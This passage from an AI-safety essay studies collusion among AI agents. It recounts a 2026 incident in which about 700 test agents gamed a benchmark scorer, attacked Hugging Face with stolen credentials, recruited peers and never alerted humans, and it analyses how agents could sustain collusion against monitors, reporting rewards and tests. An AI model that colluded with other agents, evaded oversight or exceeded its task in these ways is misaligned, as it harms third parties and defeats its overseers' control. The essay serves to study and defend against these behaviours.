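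The scheme also relies on an honest manager to judge the evidence. Liu and colleagues consider this reasonable because a dishonest manager could damage the system without the agents' help. But if the manager were an AI agent, the colluders might bribe it too.

### Separating the effects of roles, metrics and enforcement

None of these experiments changes only the agents' metrics or only their roles. The enforced rules in *Institutional AI* combine monitoring, fines and advice. Liu and colleagues remove parts of their scheme one at a time, but all the agents have the same kind of job. The agents in the hospital simulation differ in power as well as role. *PROVE*'s evidence-based reward comes closer to a test of metrics, although its agents all have the same job.

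A cleaner experiment could use the game in which agents must see a complete log before approving each other's work. It would compare four versions. In two, every agent would both submit and review work, and in the other two, some agents would only review. In each pair, one version would give all agents a shared team score, and the other would score reviewers only on whether they obtained the evidence and read it correctly. All four versions would use the same model, message limits, penalties and total number of reviews.

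If separating roles works by making collusion less worthwhile, splitting them should have little effect on collusion while all agents share one score. Changing the metric should reduce collusion even among agents that both produce and review work. Collusion should be lowest when reviewers have their own metric and no work of their own to get approved.

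## The Hugging Face incident: about 700 agents acting together

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. They formed a group that nobody had planned, whereas in the experiments described so far, researchers chose the payoffs and put a few agents in contact.

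*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest account of the incident. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI with a copy of the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day.

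### How the group formed

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must exploit one specified flaw in a piece of software. Each agent had its own task and its own score. Some tasks are accidentally impossible because the flaw can't be used in the required way. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These 198 tasks were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents allowed to work longer were also more likely to join.

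On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task used a shared internal service to post a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but the others appear never to have read these messages, so their absence doesn't count as refusal.

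The agents wanted a passing score. Within hours they had found a general way to work out the answer to any of their tasks, but they believed an automated scorer would also check how each agent had obtained it. Their main shared project was getting past this check. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI ran no such check, which made much of the group's work unnecessary.

### Coordinators and recruits

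About ten hours after the board started, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget, so it could work longer before its run ended. The founder handed over its notes, and the newcomer became the main organiser. While active, it sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to it.

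It had no formal authority over the others. The agents developed their own rules, which let an agent claim a piece of shared work, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. These rules worked unevenly. One agent waited for a reply, announced a countdown and acted only when nobody objected. Another gave the board about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan before going ahead.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work but had different coordinators. Early on July 11, one agent gained access to some of the company's data, and another confirmed the result on the board. Hundreds of agents then switched to the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined, although some may have taken part only briefly.

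Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to their task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
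| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The two investigations disagree about the agents' main motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mostly wanted to understand the scorer. They classified this as the primary motive of about 60% of agents, and looking for solutions or other agents' records as the primary motive of about 30%. The motive affects how far the attack was a joint project, because a solution helps only agents with that task, while knowledge of the scorer could help everyone. But Wijk and colleagues did not check the classifications closely, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate.

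### Why some agents gave up their own runs

Some agents risked ruining their own chances by running experiments that could help the group learn more about the scoring. The main organiser appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer. Several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs.

Many volunteers believed they had little to lose because they had already seen an answer they weren't supposed to have and expected the scorer to disqualify them for it. One agent that still had a very large budget worried about forfeiting its chance, but other agents urged it on, and it concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent promised to volunteer and then tried to delay. A recruiter pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the result would help hundreds of others, and the agent appears to have gone ahead.

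At least one agent put its own score ahead of the group. It had proposed a kind of experiment, then cancelled its own version minutes before submitting its work because it judged the benefit too small to justify the risk to its score.

### What the agents that held back did

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and refused to join. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but continued to investigate them with stolen credentials. A third asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset. A fourth vetoed this as an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the third dropped the idea. The fourth agent probably took part in the attack itself.

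Wijk and colleagues found no agent that alerted a human. They searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to reach a person. Some treated the message board as the proper authority, and one asked the board for urgent containment after finding an exposed key. A reporting channel might have helped, but the agents that noticed they had none didn't look for one, even though agents on the board spent days getting around other obstacles.

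In the transcripts, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. For many of the agents, the transcripts contradict early reports such as Fortune (2026), which in July described them as completing a task without knowing that they were hacking.

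### Why the group held together

In the theory of repeated games, players stay loyal because they value future cooperation. These agents had little future together, because each run ended when the agent submitted its work or used up its budget. Yet recruiters found volunteers among agents that were about to finish, and several agents passed on their knowledge before their runs ended. If they had helped each other only in return for later favours, help should have declined towards the end of a run. Explicit trades were also very rare. In one of the few examples, an agent offered to run a process that might help another if the other did the same for it.

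The agents also didn't need to be patient to stay loyal, because they had nothing to gain by reporting the others. There is no sign that OpenAI had offered them a reward for reporting, and an agent that reported would have risked stopping research it hoped to benefit from. This matches the version of the reporting game in which an agent gains less from reporting than from colluding. The incident therefore doesn't show whether such a group would hold together if its members were offered a substantial reward for reporting.

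An agent gave up little by sharing information except some of its budget. It could still use whatever it shared, and another agent's success didn't lower its own score. Each new member of a cartel has to receive part of a fixed profit, but a new member of this group took nothing from the others and might contribute a discovery, so growth made the group stronger.

The agents could still have waited for others to do the work, much as firms outside a cartel profit from its high prices. Wijk and colleagues noticed no such free riding. An agent with an impossible task had few better uses for its budget, which may explain most of the ordinary contributions. It doesn't fully explain why some agents gave up a chance they thought they might still have.

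Training is one possible explanation. OpenAI had trained the main model to work with other agents through an official tool. It later found in a review that agents had occasionally improvised their own channels during training, even without this tool, and that training had reinforced the habit. Wijk and colleagues add that agents may have taken requests from other agents as instructions, and one researcher told them that the collaboration training could explain this. Consistent with this, one volunteer wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective." If many agents were following what they took to be orders, the group was partly a chain of command, and a theory based on what each member stood to gain would explain only some of the group's behaviour.

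At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, and all eleven of the attack's leading coordinators were gone by early that day. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process, rather than a collapse within the group, probably ended these runs, though they don't know why. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13. OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its own agents until July 20.

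### How many independent decisions 700 agents made

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a single internal research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards. None of the 700 agents alerted a human. If they had all decided independently, this would suggest that each had less than about a 0.4% chance of doing so. But nearly all of them were copies of one model, so the evidence is much weaker than that.

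A few of the copies refused or limited what they did. But sharing a model wasn't the only reason the agents acted alike. The board showed each arriving agent that others had already joined, and some cited this as a reason to continue. Replacing some of the copies with a different model would remove the similarity that comes from sharing a model, but not the board's influence.

The two models may have joined the attack at different rates. Among 1,196 transcripts of agents that used the board, 122 came from GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol accounted for 5% of the 700 attackers, roughly 30% of its agents on the board joined the attack, compared with roughly 60% for the research model. These estimates rely on rounded figures, and Wijk and colleagues do not report joining rates by model. The agents may also have had different budgets or start times. Even if the gap is real, using a model that joins 30% of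 the time is a weak safeguard.

### What the incident can show about separate roles

The agents took on different roles, with some coordinating, some recruiting, and others specialising in one part of the attack. But they created these roles to serve the group, and the roles gave them no reason to oppose each other. The agents all had the same kind of task and expected the same kind of scorer to judge them. None had the job of checking the others or earned anything by stopping them. The incident therefore shows that agents can defect in large numbers when their incentives are not separated, but it doesn't test whether separate incentives would have prevented this.

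OpenAI had relied on isolation instead, and a single shared service was enough to undo it. This is evidence against relying on blocked communication alone, but we can infer little from it about a system in which some agents have a reason to report what they see.

The closest evidence on specialised monitors comes from tests after the attack. OpenAI had a second model review records of the incident and reports that this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. These are the company's own results, and the attacking agents had no chance to influence either monitor.

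Detection also helps only if someone acts on it. On June 27, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were already using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The investigation illustrates a problem with using a model to monitor agents that run on the same model. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. A second copy then suggested that the first had overstated the concern, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the conduct.

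Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model had lied to them but could not rule it out. Their finding that no agent alerted a human depends on the model's search, as do the figures on motives. They checked samples by hand, caught several errors, and expect that others remain. Their records cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board between July 7 and July 13. OpenAI chose the investigation's dates, agreed on its seven questions with the investigators, and could redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues say that no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They could not run the main research model themselves, so they could not test whether its copies would have reported the attack if offered a reward or assigned to watch the others.

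## What is unproven without a coalition-proof guarantee

To rule out another group like the one that attacked Hugging Face, an operator would need a guarantee that no set of its agents could gain by colluding. No system of AI agents has such a guarantee. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues that designers can prevent collusion even among AI systems far more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about advanced AI, thinks such systems would find a way around the design.

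### Drexler's argument

Drexler made his case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute. It concerns "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. A developer could have several oracles check each other's answers, and a common objection is that they would deceive the developer together. Drexler replies that collusion depends on conditions the developer controls:

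- A deception is harder to arrange when it has to include more systems.
- It is fragile if it fails unless everyone joins. With several critics, any one of them might expose a false answer.
- Systems with different histories and opposed objectives have less reason to side with each other.
- Systems that make a single decision each, and can't see most of what the others do, can't reward loyalty or punish betrayal.
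- Coordination is harder when the systems lack common knowledge of their situation.

Drexler's later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* adds limits on communication. It also separates the roles of proposing, choosing, executing and overseeing plans, and leaves the choice to people.

His other main premise is that developers have ordinary reasons to choose these conditions. Competing proposals improve the answers, varied critics catch more mistakes, and a fixed model without memory gives stable results. He also assumes that developers can control what information each system receives.

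Of these premises, removing memory has the best support, since wiping both agents' memories ended collusion in every history Cahyono tested. There is much less evidence that size alone makes a group fragile, since the Hugging Face group became stronger as it grew. A large group is fragile only if a single member can spoil the plan and has a reason to.

### The objection and the missing theorem

In a 2022 exchange with Drexler, Yudkowsky restated the standard objection that if twenty systems much smarter than us would all do better by working together than by betraying each other, we shouldn't expect our arrangements to stop them. They might find a strategy that nobody had considered. For example, each could simulate the others and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return.

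Drexler answered that this concern had led people to dismiss promising approaches, and that dismissing them requires something like a theorem, not just an appeal to how smart the systems are. In 2019 he had quoted a similar complaint by Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, that the case for robust collusion rests on assumptions nobody has spelled out.

Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof, because in some possible set of twenty superintelligent systems, one would betray the others. He also granted that people might keep weaker systems from cooperating, but doubted that those systems could do enough to protect the world from stronger ones. So part of the disagreement is about how capable a system must be to be useful.

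Drexler has no theorem either. He claims that *some* arrangements prevent collusion, so one arrangement that fails doesn't refute him. But an operator needs to know whether its own arrangement works, and his list of conditions isn't enough to determine that. The existing theorems don't prove Yudkowsky's position, though. The folk theorem and Ali and Liu's results show that patient players *can* sustain collusion, and they assume payoffs that nobody has established for trained models.

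Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a further reason for doubt in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine children who govern a city of sociopaths and pay informers from a treasure chest, which works only until the sociopaths can seize the chest. Likewise, the payoff of 3 for a report in the reporting game exists only while the principal controls what it pays with.

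They add that the gain from collusion could rise sharply at a critical moment. If AI systems were about to help people build a superintelligence that served humanity, this might be their last chance to take control. If colluding were then worth 100 to each agent and a report were still worth 3, even an agent that ignored the future would have no reason to betray the others. This assumes that the agents want control. Drexler disputes that for systems built to do bounded tasks, arguing that they would only waste resources by pursuing long-term goals.

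*A Common Sense Case for Mutually Misaligned AGIs Allying* gives a simpler version of the objection. A pre-industrial tribe tries to play two colonial powers against each other. The powers hate each other more than they dislike the tribe, but talk to each other far more often than to the tribe. They soon learn what the tribe has offered, and each can make the other a better offer. A principal's reward for reporting is also an offer that agents could discuss and outbid. Limiting communication between the agents would help, as long as the limits held.

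But agents also have ways to trust each other that don't depend on long conversations or a shared future.

### Agents that read each other's code

Suppose A and B play the reporting game once, and each acts through a program that can read the other's code. A program called CliqueBot colludes if its partner's code is identical to its own, and is otherwise honest. Two CliqueBots collude and get 2 each. If B switches to any other program, A's CliqueBot is honest, and B can get at most 1. Neither agent gains by switching, so collusion is stable in a single round, however impatient the agents are.

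This is a *program equilibrium*, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes the general result as a folk theorem for programs. Programs that read each other's code can sustain, in a single round, the outcomes that would otherwise require repetition.

CliqueBot is brittle because it won't cooperate with a willing partner whose code differs from its own by even one character. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a more flexible program called DupocBot. In the reporting game, DupocBot would search for a proof, up to a set length, that its partner will collude with it. If it found none, it would be honest.

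Two DupocBots collude if their search limit is large enough, even though each first needs a proof that the other will collude. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Roughly, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. Here the statement is that both programs collude. If a short enough proof of this existed, both programs would find it and collude, which would make the statement true. By the theorem, the proof therefore exists. No partner can exploit DupocBot, because it colludes only with a program that provably colludes in return.

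CupodBot, a more trusting rule, does badly. It colludes unless it can prove that its partner won't. When it meets DupocBot, it colludes and DupocBot reports it.

Duclaux and colleagues also prove a result that favours Drexler. If each player can change what its program does without changing anything the other can observe, neither can make its behaviour depend on the other's loyalty. The stable outcomes are then exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game, those in which nobody randomises. In one round of the reporting game, the only such equilibrium is mutual honesty.

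The result covers two players and helps the principal only for some payoffs. If the payoff for a report is 1.5, mutual collusion is already a Nash equilibrium, and hiding the code doesn't remove it. In the experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency led to more cooperation, but whether this holds in general is left open.

Reading code has been less useful in practice. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), the approach proved so fragile in a 2013 tournament that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. Language models may be better at it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), they wrote programs that analysed an opponent's code and adapted to it. But a language model's own behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, and nobody can prove from those weights how the model will act.

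Two agents could avoid this problem by handing a decision to a short script that both can read and neither can change. Separating roles wouldn't stop them, because a script can specify one action for the worker and another for the reviewer. An operator would have to prevent agents from committing to such scripts, or from showing them to each other.

### Contracts between agents

An enforceable contract can make collusion stable even if the agents know nothing about each other's code. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested contracts in several games, including a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the reporting game. These contracts transfer payoff from one player to another depending on what each does.

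Suppose A and B agree that if one reports the other, the reporter must pay the reported agent 2. Reporting now brings 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 from colluding. An agent that colludes and gets reported receives 2 instead of 0. Each agent therefore does better by colluding, whatever the other does. Any payment above 1 would be enough, and it never has to be made because neither agent reports.

A larger reward for reporting only means that colluders need a larger threat to deter it. If c is the payoff from colluding and t is the payoff from reporting, the contract must make a reporter pay more than t − c. With c = 2, raising the reward from 3 to 11 raises the required payment from just over 1 to just over 9. The reward stops collusion only if it exceeds what the contract can take from a reporter.

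A *mediator*, a third party that agents can let choose for them, can achieve something similar. It announces in advance that it will collude on their behalf if both delegate, and be honest if only one does. An agent that refuses to delegate then gets at most 1.

Six language models cooperated fairly well when they had a mediator or contracts. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde reports their average performance on a scale where 0 is the outcome if nobody cooperates and 1 is full cooperation. They scored 0.07 with no device, 0.59 with repeated play, 0.70 with a mediator and 0.80 with contracts. Cooperation in these games harmed nobody, and Tewolde and his collaborators are still investigating whether the same devices would help agents collude against third parties.

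Agents couldn't rely on courts to enforce a contract, so they would need a program that none of them could alter, or a third party willing to enforce it. *A Common Sense Case for Mutually Misaligned AGIs Allying* describes a more speculative solution, in which agents jointly build a successor system that pursues a weighted mix of their goals and divides the gains. They would first have to work out how to specify a system's goals reliably, which people haven't yet done.

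Separating roles doesn't rule out contracts, but it can keep them expensive. In the reporting game, both agents gain from colluding, so a contract that only threatens punishment for breaking it is enough. A full-time reviewer gains nothing from a worker's shortcuts, so it has no reason to sign such a contract unless the worker also compensates it for the rewards it gives up. The contract removes only the risk that the reviewer will take the payment and report anyway.

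### Copies that expect to choose alike

Copies of a model can cooperate without a contract or reading each other's code if each expects the other to choose as it does. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) turns this superrational argument into an equilibrium concept. An agent considering a new strategy assumes that its partner will make the same change with probability b and otherwise keep its current strategy.

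Suppose A and B are colluding and A considers switching to honesty. With probability b, B switches too and A gets the honest payoff h. Otherwise A gets the betrayal payoff t. A keeps colluding if c ≥ bh + (1 − b)t, which gives

b ≥ (t − c)/(t − h).

This is the same threshold as the one for patience, with similarity in place of the discount factor. In the reporting game the threshold is 1/2, and raising the reward for a report to 11 raises it to 0.9. But for exact copies, b is 1, and no reward is large enough, because each copy expects that if it tries to report, the other will turn honest too and leave nothing to report.

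Honest agents face a similar temptation to switch to collusion. If A and B are both honest, A expects 2b from trying to collude, which is more than 1 whenever b is above 1/2. A larger reward for reporting doesn't change this threshold, but a penalty for being reported raises it. If an agent that colludes alone gets −3 instead of 0, honesty is stable up to b = 0.8.

Kundu and colleagues tested whether language models reason this way by giving nine of them a similarity score between 0% and 100% and having them play a prisoner's dilemma once. Six models never cooperated at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. Their full cooperation started between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores. Each figure is based on ten answers, so the exact turning points are uncertain.

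The models' beliefs about similarity were also unreliable. Gemini and Claude responded even to similarity scores based on random noise, and when models judged another model's reasoning, they tended to rate it as very similar to their own. Using different models for different roles might therefore not remove this motive, because the agents may still believe they think alike. Kundu and colleagues also cite evaluations by Anthropic in which more capable models were more favourable to this style of reasoning.

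Larger groups reduce the effect if the agents aren't exact copies. When every pair has similarity b, the payoff of n agents in such an equilibrium can fall short of their best shared outcome by up to

R(1 − bⁿ⁻¹),

where R is the gap between an agent's highest and lowest possible payoffs. At b = 0.95, the limit is 5% of that gap for two agents, 37% for ten and 99% for a hundred. The theory therefore gives a large group of similar agents almost no assurance of reaching its best joint outcome. In the experiments, too, cooperation became much harder with more than two players. For exact copies the limit is zero at any size.

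Separate roles weaken this mechanism because it assumes that everyone faces the same choice. A worker who expects the reviewer to "do what I do" learns little about what the reviewer will do, because the reviewer has a different job. A capable copy might instead work out what it would do in every role and expect the others to follow the same plan. *A Common Sense Case for Mutually Misaligned AGIs Allying* compares such agents to two suspects who know each other so well that they give the same alibi without discussing it. It is unknown to what extent trained models could do this across different jobs.

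### Pairs and larger groups

One intermediate view is that Drexler may be right about large, carefully designed groups and Yudkowsky about pairs. The main example of a pair is AI debate, in which two systems argue against each other before a judge. On this view, two unconstrained debaters become almost certain to collude as their abilities grow, while a larger group can include critics that expose collusion. But the critics would have to make their decisions separately, and copies of one model may not do so.

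In debate, one system wins only if the other loses, so they can't both raise their scores by colluding. They would collude only if they wanted something other than the score, and opposite scores don't guarantee opposite goals. Yudkowsky accepted that systems with exactly opposite goals might betray each other, but he doubted that current training methods could produce them.

### What a guarantee would have to specify

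A guarantee against coalitions would have to specify the conditions under which it holds. For example, it might be that no group of up to five agents could gain enough by colluding to offset the rewards its members would give up. To check this, an operator would need to know at least the following.

| Condition | Why it matters | What an operator can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | In a single round, honesty is coalition-proof if a report pays 3 but not if it pays 1.5 | The scores it assigns, but not directly what training has made the agents pursue |
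| Possible coalitions | A system that withstands pairs may fail against larger groups | The number of agents, if it controls when new ones start |
| Channels | Agents that can talk privately can plan joint moves | The capacity of known channels, but not the absence of unknown ones |
| Side payments | Members that gain can compensate those that lose | Transfers of money or credit, but favours only roughly |
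| Time horizon | Future rounds allow rewards and punishments | How long agents keep memories and partners, and roughly how their behaviour changes with both |
| What agents know of one another | Agents can respond to each other's code, history or similarity | What it tells them, and what they say they believe |

The channels between agents are a particular problem, because a guarantee based on OpenAI's plan to keep its agents isolated would have failed as soon as one agent found the shared service.

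Even with every entry in the table filled in, a proof would show only that agents that maximise the game's stated payoffs have no profitable way to collude, and a trained model may not maximise those payoffs. Many of the agents in Cahyono's study kept colluding after their reward had ended. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident gave up their own chance of a passing score, which Duclaux and colleagues cite as a puzzle for standard game theory. A full guarantee would also have to limit how far trained agents can depart from the behaviour it assumes, and there is no known way to prove such a limit for a large language model.

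Operators can sometimes reduce what a guarantee has to cover. In a search method called branch and bound, a program looks for the best solution to a problem and discards only options it can prove are worse than one it has already found. AI systems could suggest where to look first. If they colluded to give bad suggestions, the search would take longer, but the answer would still be correct. This works only where a simple program can check every step, which excludes most of the work people want agents to review.

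### Why testing can't replace a guarantee

Ten agents can form 2¹⁰ − 10 − 1 = 1,013 coalitions of two or more. Twenty agents can form more than a million. An ordinary test run shows only which of these coalitions formed. To find out whether a particular group would collude if it had the opportunity, an operator has to give it one, as *Colosseum* did when it opened a private channel between two agents. Testing each coalition of ten agents 90 times would take 91,170 runs.

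Suppose the operator instead tests the whole system in 90 independent runs and sees no collusion. If the true rate of collusion is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)⁹⁰.

The chance of seeing no collusion in the test runs falls to 5% when the true collusion rate, p, is about 3.3%, so a clean result is still compatible with a rate of about 3%. In a system that handles 10,000 tasks a day, a 3% rate would mean 300 cases of collusion daily. To bring the upper limit on the rate down to 0.1%, the operator would need about 3,000 clean runs.

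The runs also have to be independent. In Cahyono's study, GPT-6-Luna reviewers approved none of 45 pieces of faulty work. If those were 45 independent results, the upper limit on the approval rate is about 6%. But the 45 cases came from 15 histories with three episodes each. If the episodes from one history always had the same outcome, there were only 15 independent results, and the limit is about 18%.

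These calculations also assume that agents behave the same way after the test. Duclaux and colleagues note that a program can behave perfectly on every test input and differently on all others, so testing deters misconduct only if the program can't distinguish real inputs from test inputs. In their result on hidden changes, agents have trouble trusting each other if they can change their behaviour without anyone noticing, but the same ability also makes it hard for the operator to trust them.

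A trained model isn't an arbitrary program, and good behaviour across many varied tests is evidence about what it will do elsewhere. But there is no formula for how strong that evidence is in situations unlike the tests. Agents may also look for signs of how an operator will evaluate them. The agents in the Hugging Face incident put much of their effort into understanding a scorer.

### Inferring who belongs to a coalition

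An operator can also design tests that reveal which agents are working together. *Deviate or Not* (Xu, Feng and Fang, 2024) shows how to do this when agents belong to hidden coalitions whose members share their rewards.

The basic test is an offer to one agent, j. If j accepts, it loses 1 and another agent, i, gains 2. If j refuses, nothing changes. An agent that cares only about its own payoff refuses. But if i and j pool their rewards, accepting brings them 2 − 1 = 1 in total, so j accepts.

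An operator can combine many such offers in one round and find each agent's partners by repeatedly halving the set of candidates. Suppose four agents have secretly formed two pairs, 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. In the first round, each agent gets offers that would benefit the agents with lower numbers. Agents 3 and 4 each accept at least one, so each has a partner with a lower number. In the second round, both get an offer that would benefit only agent 1. Agent 4 accepts and agent 3 refuses, so 4 is paired with 1, and 3 with 2.

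The method takes at most log₂ n + 2 rounds for n agents, so a thousand agents need no more than 11 rounds. It needs more rounds if the operator can use only auctions, because each auction has a single winner and reveals less.

This speed depends on strong assumptions. Each agent belongs permanently to exactly one coalition. Members pool their rewards completely and choose the best joint response, and the operator sees every choice without error. Xu and colleagues leave open what happens if coalitions change, if observations are noisy, or if agents know about the method and respond strategically. A coalition that recognised the test could refuse each offer, forgoing a reward of only 1.

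Language models could also produce false alarms. A model trained to be helpful might accept a small loss to benefit a stranger, and the operator would wrongly infer a coalition.

The test can also miss the kind of collusion in the reporting game. A and B never pool their rewards, and each colludes only because it expects to gain from future rounds. If B were offered a one-off choice to lose 1 so that A gains 2, it would refuse, and the operator would conclude that the two agents were acting independently.
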